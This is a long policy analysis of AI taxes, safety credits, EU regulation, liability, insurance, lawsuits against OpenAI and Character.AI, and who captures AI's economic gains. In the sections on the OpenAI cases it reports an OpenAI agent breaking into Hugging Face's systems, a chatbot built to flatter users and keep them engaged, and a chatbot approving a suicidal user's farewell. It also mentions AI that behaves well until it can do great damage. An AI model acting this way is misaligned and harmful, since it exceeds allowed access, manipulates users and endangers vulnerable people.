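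*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a more detailed version of the research credit. It proposes a 25% credit for spending on AI safety and security. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and keep a public policy on how it manages risk as its models become more capable. The credit would expire after ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in that year's budget package.

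A 25% credit makes a dollar of research cost the company 75 cents. It would encourage work that a company was already close to doing, but it is too small to change many harder decisions. In the worked example at the start, the safer design cost $2 more to make and did $4 less harm. A 25% credit would cover only 50 cents of that extra cost, so the company would keep the harmful design. A credit large enough to change that decision would pass the whole extra cost to taxpayers, whereas a tax on harm would leave it with the company and its customers.

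Requiring safety spending to rise could also produce odd results. If a company increases its safety budget from $100 million to $101 million, a credit on the full budget costs the government $25.25 million for $1 million of new research. A credit on only the increase costs $250,000. Under either version, spending heavily this year makes it harder for a company to qualify next year.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as safety. The proposal covers eight areas, including research on effective interaction between people and AI, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary product development. A drug company can show that regulators approved its drug, but AI safety has no comparable endpoint. Narotzki adds that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge these claims, and that companies could move abroad to escape penalties.

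The strongest argument for credits is political. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* points out that credits don't require American senators to argue for restricting American companies. A credit that supports useful research may well be better than a harm tax that never passes. But the credit does little about a company that does plenty of safety research and then releases a dangerous model.

In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Reuven Avi-Yonah (2025), a tax lawyer at the University of Michigan, proposes scoring AI programs on harms such as false statements and copyright infringement, then taxing their income according to the scores. Officials could revise the scores as the technology changed. But an income tax is a strange choice, because a harmful program that made no profit would owe nothing. Avi-Yonah also wants companies to put each program in a separate legal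 shell, which could leave very little money to compensate anyone the program harmed.

### Which harms can a tax reach?

The case for a tax is much stronger when the harm, or something closely connected to it, can be measured. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) consider what a government could tax for each of the main harms from AI. Their clearest example is the pressure that data centers put on local electricity and water supplies, because utilities already measure each customer's use.

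A tax on electricity use would encourage developers to build more efficient models. But utilities also build for demand that may never arrive, and they can spread the cost over everyone's bills. A tax on the capacity that a data center reserves would address this problem more directly. Ohio has a special tariff that requires large data centers to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. A center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 still pays for 85 megawatts.

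Faivre and Cen count rising electricity prices as an externality. But when demand from data centers raises the price, households lose money and power producers gain it. That may be unfair, but it isn't by itself a loss to society as a whole. The case for a corrective tax is stronger when households have to pay for grid upgrades that only the data centers need, or when power stations cause pollution that nobody pays for.

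Other harms are much harder to tax. Nobody knows in advance which of a model's abilities criminals will use in cyberattacks, and any estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is speculative. False information spreads so widely that officials can rarely trace the damage to one company. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes suit violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, since a company might treat the tax as a fee for continuing them.

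They suggest taxing close to the user when harm grows with use, and close to the developer when the harm is hard to reverse. By that reasoning, electricity use is a good thing to tax. If a powerful model is released without safeguards, a tax based on the first month's usage comes too late, because the important moment is the release. Approval rules also have their clearest advantage in such cases.

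Taxes have a practical advantage in the United States because Congress can pass them through a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. The revenue could also pay for the experts that any approval system would need.

### How Europe regulates AI models

The European Union has chosen rules through its AI Act, adopted in 2024, which bans some uses of AI and places heavier duties on riskier ones. Guerreiro and colleagues consider Articles 57 and 60 similar to their own proposal because they provide for regulatory sandboxes and testing before full release.

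The resemblance is weaker for the large models behind chatbots, which the Act calls general-purpose models. A developer can release one without approval but must document it. If the model is among the most powerful, the developer must also test it for serious risks itself, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

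The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, demand changes, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Europe therefore has something like the second stage of two-stage approval without the first. The Commission can act when evidence shows that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't decide beforehand how many people may use it. This is reasonable for harms that build up slowly and that a company can stop by switching the model off. It protects much less against a model that does its worst damage in the first week, or one whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

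The fines also differ from a tax on harm. A company with revenue of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion for breaking the rules, even if nobody was hurt. If it followed every rule and its model still did €10 billion of damage, it would owe no fine under the Act. The fines give companies a reason to follow the rules, so their effect on harm depends on whether the rules prevent it. Avi-Yonah doubts that legislators can classify AI by risk in a way that will remain appropriate as the technology changes.

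Withdrawal is a stronger threat, since the company would lose its European sales of the model. But European businesses that relied on the model would suffer too, so the Commission may be reluctant to use this power except in extreme cases. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although an AI system can do damage at that stage too.

The United States has leaned toward making companies pay after harm occurs, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, although California and other states have also passed AI laws. Relying on liability makes the most sense if developers understand the risks better than officials do and courts can make them pay for the damage when they are wrong.

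## Can liability make AI companies pay for the harm they cause?

Courts can make an AI company pay for harm only if the injured people sue and win, and the company has enough money. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four tests for choosing between liability and safety rules: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company can pay for the harm it does, whether its victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

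### Shavell's tests applied to AI

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, which is an advantage when they understand a risk better than officials do. AI developers know how they trained a model and what went wrong in testing, and officials depend mostly on developers for this information. The advantage is smaller for AI catastrophes, because nobody has experience of them and developers have a financial reason to play down the risk.

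Safety rules have an advantage over liability when a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused. The largest AI companies can easily afford ordinary injury claims, but none could pay for the damage from a pandemic that someone started with its model's help.

Companies also escape liability when nobody sues. A person who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice has a record of the conversation, but someone who loses their savings to a scam email may never learn that an AI model wrote it, let alone whose model it was. If a model does a little harm to each of ten million people, it may not be worthwhile for any of them to hire a lawyer.

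Safety rules cost money every year even if nothing goes wrong, while lawsuits cost money only after an injury. This difference usually favors liability when many companies do something that rarely hurts anyone. But it is a weak argument against regulating the most powerful AI models, because officials would have to supervise only a handful of developers.

The tests therefore favor liability for ordinary injuries that victims can trace to a company, and safety rules for catastrophes. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) explains why a government would normally want both. Regulators know too little to set exactly the right rule, and companies take too little care under liability alone because they may avoid a suit or be unable to pay. With both, officials can set a looser rule than they would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits gives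 companies a reason to do more than the rule requires. Companies lose that reason if following the rule protects them from being sued.

### What a victim has to prove

Negligence makes a company pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for injuries the defect causes, often without proof that the seller was careless.

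The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when nobody knows how to make a product safer. Suppose a chatbot earns $4 per user but causes $5 of harm to other people, and no available precaution would help. Under negligence, the company would probably keep selling it, because it neglected no precaution. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm, so it would lose $1 per user and stop selling the chatbot.

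Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability for the most advanced AI systems. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil compares them to dynamite and wild animals, whose owners already pay for the harm they do even if they were careful. Bryan and Teodoridis raise the main objection, which is that full liability can discourage useful innovation.

### When the harm is larger than the company

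Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. The company can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. A $2 billion precaution that removed the risk would leave society $3 billion better off, but the company won't buy it, because it would spend $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.5 billion.

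Economists call such a company judgment-proof. It would owe more for a harm than its assets can pay, so the law can't fully deter it. Weil points out in the Noema essay that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. The company in the example would gain nothing by cutting the possible harm from $500 billion to $100 billion.

A company worth more than $200 billion would buy the precaution, because a 1% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of more than $2 billion. Liability therefore deters rich companies better than start-ups. It also gives a rich company an incentive to put its most dangerous work into a separate business with few assets.

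The table shows how several remedies would change the company's decision, assuming that insurers charge a premium equal to the claims they expect to pay and lower it if the company takes the precaution.

| Remedy | Company's expected saving from the precaution | Does it spend the $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $0.5 billion | No |
| Punitive damages, if small accidents have a 10% chance | $5 billion | Yes |
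| Punitive damages, if small accidents have a 2% chance | $1.5 billion | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $10 billion | $0.6 billion | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $450 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Guarantee fund shared by five such companies | $0.5 billion | No, unless the others insist |
| Liability for a parent company worth $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

### Punitive damages for near misses

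Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation, to punish or deter. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that when an AI system causes an accident its developer can pay for, the court should also award punitive damages for the larger disaster that the developer risked but didn't cause.

Suppose the carelessness in the example also creates a 10% chance of a $100 million accident, and the same precaution would prevent both. The company could pay only $50 billion of the $500 billion catastrophe, leaving $450 billion uncompensated. Since the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, the expected uncompensated loss is $4.5 billion. If the court adds $45 billion to the damages for the small accident, the 10% chance of paying it raises the company's expected costs by the same $4.5 billion. The company now expects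 to lose about as much as society does, so it buys the precaution.

If the small accident has only a 2% chance, the court would have to add $225 billion, which the company doesn't have. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of the proposal, Weil accepts that it can deter large incidents only if smaller, likelier ones are associated with them. So it would do little about an AI system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

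Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer could stop its chatbot from giving embarrassing answers and leave a more dangerous ability untouched. Weil replies that the damages should depend on how closely the small accident is connected to the large risk. That is the right principle, but to apply it, a court would have to estimate how much a precaution against one kind of accident would reduce the chance of another kind that has never happened.

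The court would also need to know that the chance of catastrophe was 1%. Officials need the same number to set a tax on expected harm, and experts would disagree about it just as much in court. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 450 times the compensation.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate the most advanced AI directly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals with the central problem, that developers create risks for other people. The first argument is stronger for catastrophes, because Weil's remedy depends on warnings that may never come, while a safety rule can require the $2 billion precaution before anyone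 gets hurt.

### Making someone else pay

A government could require AI companies to carry insurance. In a talk at Harvard, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil suggested that the required coverage should rise with a model's dangerous abilities. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer and charge it more for taking risks. Because coverage would be mandatory, an insurer could also block a reckless developer by refusing to cover it, much as a regulator could under an approval rule. But developers would look for the most lenient insurer, and no insurer could pay a $450 billion claim.

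The American nuclear industry combines insurance with a guarantee fund. Each large reactor must have $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the extra cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. A fund like this compensates victims better than one bankrupt company could. It doesn't directly make the careless company more careful, because most of the extra money comes from other companies. In the example, five companies worth $50 billion each would together expect to lose $2.5 billion from one member's risk, so they would gain by making that member take the $2 billion precaution, if the fund's rules let them.

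Courts usually don't make a parent company pay the debts of a business it owns. Changing that rule would stop a rich AI company from avoiding liability by putting its dangerous work in a poor subsidiary. It would also make large companies less willing to own risky start-ups, including useful ones, and it wouldn't affect AI companies that have no parent.

Executives can't add much to a $500 billion compensation fund, but personal liability may still change their decisions. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the company and has $500 million in other assets. A $2 billion precaution would cost the executive $2 million through those shares, but it would remove a 1% chance of losing the $500 million, an expected loss of $5 million, so the executive would buy it. An executive with fewer shares might go too far and waste shareholders' money on precautions that do little good. In practice, companies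 often promise to pay their executives' damages or insure them, which removes much of the effect. Plaintiffs are already trying to hold executives personally liable. The law firm Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) on behalf of an anonymous woman names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside four OpenAI entities.

### Can insurers price the risk?

Insurers can price car insurance because millions of accidents happen every year. AI has a short record of claims, and a new model may behave quite differently from the last one. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one flaw could also harm customers of all of them at once, so an insurer can't count on most of its policies staying free of claims.

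Many insurers have therefore tried to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. Under these exclusions, a business may have to pay for a chatbot's mistake even if its policy would have covered the same mistake by an employee.

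Some insurers instead see AI risk as a new market. Munich Re sells cover for AI systems that perform worse than their makers promised, and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London cover losses from AI errors. These policies suit limited, measurable failures, such as a customer service chatbot that gives wrong answers.

The insurance available to AI companies is still tiny compared with the worst possible harm. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than 0.1% of the $500 billion in the example. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimated that insurers worldwide paid $137 billion for natural disasters in 2024, so a single AI company could not get $450 billion of cover unless governments provided most of it.

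### Liability law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, and the harms covered include medically recognized psychological injury and the loss of personal data. A developer that still controls the software's updates can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale.

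Proving that an AI system was defective is hard for someone who can't see inside it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

But the directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a hospital that loses money in an AI-assisted cyberattack can't use it. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or invasions of privacy. In most countries, a company can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could be important for AI models, which sometimes have abilities their developers didn't expect.

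The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps by making it easier to prove that someone's fault in using or developing AI had caused harm, including discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose claims fall outside the product rules have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

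The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so most cases depend on state rules that judges developed for other products. Defendants have argued that a chatbot provides words or a service and is therefore not a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for users' posts, probably gives a company less protection for text generated by its own model.

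California has gone further than most states. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system there can't defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. People injured by violations of the state's companion chatbot law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The state's law on the most powerful models relies on fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Such a fine is much too small to replace the missing incentive in the judgment-proof example.

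Senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, if the developers publish technical information about their models.

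### The cases against OpenAI

The largest group of AI injury cases concerns ChatGPT. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge brought together 13 suits accusing OpenAI of harming users' mental health and pushing some to suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager, filed one of the suits. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

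Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI told parents and other users its product was safe when it was not, which is similar to the main charge against Meta. The states say that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and emotionally human to keep people using it, and collected children's data without proper consent.

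The states also object to harm to people who never used ChatGPT. Their complaints cite a July incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Besides penalties and damages, the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT. Some want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would be close to an approval rule, because a judge would decide whether the evidence of safety was good enough.

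OpenAI denies responsibility. In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that the teenager had broken its terms of use, that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

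OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known is much weaker when a user states a plan openly than when they reveal little. In one conversation quoted in the 2026 article on chatbot violence, a man told ChatGPT that he was about to end his life, and it replied with an approving farewell. Even then, OpenAI can dispute whether the reply affected the outcome. A family has to show that a safer chatbot would probably have prevented the death, which is hard to prove when the person was already suicidal.

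OpenAI says it has made ChatGPT safer with parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to a user's age. It introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and all the incidents in the states' complaints may have happened before then, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. If OpenAI introduced these protections partly because of the earlier suits, liability has already had some effect, but OpenAI also had other reasons to act because it faced so many critics.

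### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots modeled on celebrities and fictional characters, was valued at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families also sued. The company settled five of the cases in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reported that it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets at the time, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

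Lawsuits weren't the main reason Character.AI ran out of money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's court declaration that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026. The company did list possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators among the causes.

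Bidders have offered a little over $52 million for Character.AI's assets. A company called Smirks and Pangs would take over the app for more than $32 million in cash and other benefits, and Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The Los Angeles jury that ruled against Meta and Google awarded one young woman $6 million. Even if Character.AI owed nothing to anyone else, $52 million would pay for only eight awards of that size.

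Injured people also have to share the money with other creditors. They usually rank behind lenders that hold collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy, and equally with ordinary suppliers. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), so victims generally couldn't pursue the buyers for harm that happened before the sale. This raises the price buyers will pay, which helps creditors as a group, but it also lets the product continue without the debts from that harm.

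The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology, bought out its investors and brought its founders back to Google. The deal came a few months before Garcia sued. The families also sued Google, which joined the settlements in 2026. Without a rich defendant like Google, later victims may collect little, even though the company's early investors did very well.

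The states have focused on how the chatbots will operate after the sale. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, dozens of attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The proposed deal leaves out the accounts and data of users under 18. The court has scheduled a sale hearing for 7 and 8 December.

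## Who receives the gains from large technology firms today?

Most of the money that large technology companies generate goes to shareholders, employees and suppliers, and a small part goes to damages and settlements. Users also get a great deal of value that never becomes money, because they pay little or nothing for search, social media and AI chatbots. Governments get less than one might expect. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together made $414 billion of profit in the United States in 2025 and paid about $18 billion of it in federal income tax, according to *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy. The institute is a research group that wants companies to pay more tax, but it takes these numbers from the companies' annual reports.

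### What users would want in return

Free online services have no price, so economists estimate their consumer surplus by offering people money to give them up. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked each Facebook user to make one choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum that varied across users from $1 to $1,000. The share of people who refused each sum gives a demand curve. The researchers promised to carry out one in every 200 choices, so a careless answer could cost someone money. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the samples were too small to tell whether Facebook had become less valuable.

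The researchers also collected about 65,000 answers from Americans about giving up whole categories of service for a year, this time with no money at stake.

| Service | Median compensation for a year without it, 2017 |
|---|---|
| All search engines | $17,530 |
| All email | $8,414 |
| All digital maps | $3,648 |
| All online video | $1,173 |
| All online shopping | $842 |
| All social media | $322 |
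| All online music | $168 |
| All instant messaging | $155 |

*The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the figure for search hard to believe. Some suspicion is reasonable, since nobody in the survey had to live without a search engine, and many people were probably imagining doing their jobs without one. But even a tenth of that figure for each of 250 million people would be more than $400 billion a year, about three times Alphabet's US profit.

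Not all of this is due to Google, because most people would use another search engine if Google disappeared. In the experiment described earlier, most Google users who were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks accepted, so Google's advantage over Bing was worth less than about $260 a year to them.

Newer estimates for social media are higher. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, surveyed 9,395 Americans in late 2023 and gave one in a hundred the chance to act on their choices for real money. The average user wanted $101 to leave Facebook for a month, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. Each platform produced between $53 billion and $215 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States. The per-user figures are averages, which a few devoted users can pull far above the median.

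### What chatbots are worth to their users

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The figure has nearly doubled since. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. The calculation is simple:

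average compensation per month × number of users × 12 = yearly consumer surplus

$124.50 × 115 million × 12 = $172 billion.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value of chatbots to their users at $183 billion for July 2026. More people were using chatbots than in March, but the average user valued them slightly less.

Most users seem to gain a little from chatbots while a minority gain a lot, so the typical user gets far less than the average suggests. In March, half of users would have given up all chatbots for a month for about $11. If everyone had valued chatbots at that amount, the total would have been $16 billion. The 12% who refused even $500 account for about half of the average. The researchers counted each of them as wanting exactly $500, so the true total could be higher, but it could also be lower because all the offers were hypothetical.

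Collis calculated that users received about 93% of the gains from generative AI in 2024, by comparing the $97 billion with about $7 billion of US revenue. This comparison overstates the companies' share, because revenue also has to cover their costs, and it is out of date. The 2026 paper compares its $172 billion with a forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025. OpenAI alone now takes in that much in a little over four months, including revenue from business customers.

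### What the surveys leave out

These experiments measure how much money people would accept to give up a service, which is usually more than they would pay to have it. Brynjolfsson and Collis defend this measure on the grounds that users already have the service, but their figures aren't directly comparable with subscription prices as a result.

Participants in the experiments also consider leaving a service while everyone else stays, which can overstate the service's value, as with TikTok. Estimates for chatbots could have a milder form of this problem. About half of the users in the March survey used chatbots for work, and a freelance translator who alone lost access would lose customers to rivals who still had it. If every translator lost access, each would lose fewer customers, though the customers might pay more.

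The estimates also leave out harm to other people and harm that users do to themselves without noticing. Brynjolfsson and Collis acknowledge leaving out externalities. The 2017 figure for search is also dated, because someone who lost every search engine today could ask a chatbot instead.

### How much do innovators usually keep?

The economist William Nordhaus found that innovators keep very little of the value they create. When a company discovers a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving as profit, or competition can force it to lower its price. If innovators usually kept the saving, profits would rise with productivity and prices would fall relatively little. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) describes how Nordhaus applied a model of this process to American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Innovators collected about 7% of an innovation's benefit at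 first, and their profit from it then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and rivals copied the idea or improved on it.

Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever. The innovator collects $7 in the first year, and that amount falls by 20% each year. At an interest rate of 9%, the benefit to society is worth $1,211 today and the innovator's profit is worth $26, or 2.2% of the total. The 9% rate is an assumption chosen to match Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2%, which counted only economic rent (profit above the normal return on investment).

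Nordhaus used the estimate to question the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Technology companies had gained about $6 trillion in value, which would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the benefit from their innovations. If they kept the share he had estimated for the economy as a whole, the gain should have been about $400 billion. Investors in AI companies face the same risk, because AI could be worth trillions of dollars to society and still be a poor investment if competition passes most of the benefit to users.

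Large platforms may keep much more than 2% of the benefit because rivals struggle to take their customers. If profit in the example shrank by 2% a year instead of 20%, the innovator's share would rise from 2.2% to 5.7%. If the innovator also started with 20% of the benefit, it would keep 16%. Google's default contracts slowed this loss of profit in search. On social media, users' friends have a similar effect, and Aral and colleagues attribute 8% to 24% of a platform's value to users' direct connections.

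According to Boing Boing's *Facebook is worth much less to its users than search and email* (2018), the economist and journalist Tim Harford noticed that people surveyed valued search about 50 times as highly as social media, yet the companies that provide search and email were nowhere near 50 times as valuable as Facebook. Facebook therefore seemed to keep an unusually large share of the value it created.

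A rough calculation supports this. If Facebook and Instagram each give Americans between $53 billion and $215 billion of consumer surplus a year, together they give between $106 billion and $430 billion. Meta's US profit in 2025 was $79 billion, which would be between 16% and 43% of profit and consumer surplus combined. This share isn't comparable with Nordhaus's 2.2%, since it includes the normal return, mixes different years and ignores what advertisers gain. But the difference is so large that the economy-wide average is probably a poor guide to Meta.

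### How can a company that loses money create value?

AI developers are in a very different position from Meta. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before.

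A company can make losses on this scale and still provide a large benefit to society. In the earlier example, a user pays $20 a month for a chatbot and would pay up to $50. If the company now spends $42 a month on that user, including a share of the cost of developing the model, it loses $22, the user gains $30, and total surplus is $8. A tax on profit would raise nothing, because there is no profit. Investors fund part of the user's gain by covering the company's loss. If the company raised its price to $42 to cover its costs, the user would still subscribe but would gain only $8.

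*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all unprofitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax. They won't necessarily pay the full 21% rate once they make money, because American companies can carry losses forward indefinitely and use them to offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. A company that lost $40 billion and then earned $20 billion in a later year would owe 21% of $4 billion, or $840 million, which is 4.2% of that year's profit.

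AI developers spend billions of dollars on chips, computing and staff, and that spending is income for others. Nvidia, Microsoft and other suppliers profit from it, and engineers pay income tax on their salaries. The government therefore collects some tax from the AI boom even when the best-known AI companies owe none on their profits.

### What workers get

Technology companies pay many employees partly in stock, so some of the shareholders' gains go to staff. When employees receive the stock, companies may deduct its value at that time, which can be far more than the expense they originally reported to investors. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta saved $9.5 billion in federal tax this way in 2025. At a 21% tax rate, that corresponds to about $45 billion of extra pay. In *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) count the deduction as a tax break that mostly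 benefits a few very profitable companies. But it costs the government less than it appears to, because employees usually owe income tax on the stock.

Workers elsewhere may gain if AI makes them better at their jobs. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes a system that learned from the conversations of the most skilled customer service agents and suggested their methods to novices. When the system broke down, agents who had used it still outperformed those who never had, so they had apparently learned skills they could take to another employer. The most skilled agents may benefit less, since their methods are no longer scarce. Whether any of these workers earn more depends on how much of the extra output employers have to share to keep them.

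Other workers lose their jobs. Amazon announced about 30,000 layoffs in less than a year, while its federal income tax bill fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, according to a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren that Thomson Reuters reported. A company can receive a tax cut meant to encourage investment while it is cutting jobs, because the deduction is for buying equipment and doesn't depend on hiring. These figures don't show that lower taxes or AI caused the layoffs.

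### Why the largest companies pay so little federal tax

The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21%. The table uses ITEP's figures for 2025, in billions of dollars. The fifth column shows the total savings from deducting equipment and research costs sooner, and the sixth shows the total savings from research credits, stock pay and a lower rate on some foreign sales.

| Company | US profit | Federal income tax | Tax rate | Saved through earlier deductions | Saved through other breaks |
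|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 144.4 | 11.4 | 7.9% | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| Microsoft | 100.9 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 13.6 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 1.2 | 1.4% | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Meta | 79.4 | 2.9 | 3.6% | 17.5 | 8.2 |

The savings don't exactly account for each company's tax rate, because ITEP lists only the main tax breaks and some other rules raise a company's bill. The 706 profitable corporations that ITEP studied paid an average of 10.4%, a higher rate than even Alphabet's.

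Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to the company totals in ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026). The sixth company is the bank JPMorgan Chase. ITEP counts as a tax break any gap between 21% of a company's US profit and the federal income tax it paid, whatever the reason.

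The main reason companies can pay less than 21% of their reported profit in tax is that they can deduct investment immediately. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year before counting the cost of its equipment, and spends $60 billion on servers that last six years. In its report to shareholders, it spreads the cost over six years, so it deducts $10 billion and shows a profit of $90 billion. On its tax return, it deducts the whole $60 billion at once. It owes 21% of the remaining $40 billion, or $8.4 billion, which is only 9.3% of its reported profit.

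### Is the tax cancelled or only delayed?

Companies can reply that the government will get its money later, which is true for a single purchase. If the company in the example buys no more servers, it has nothing left to deduct in the next five years, so it pays $21 billion a year on reported profits of $90 billion, a rate of 23.3%. Over all six years, it pays exactly 21% of its reported profit.

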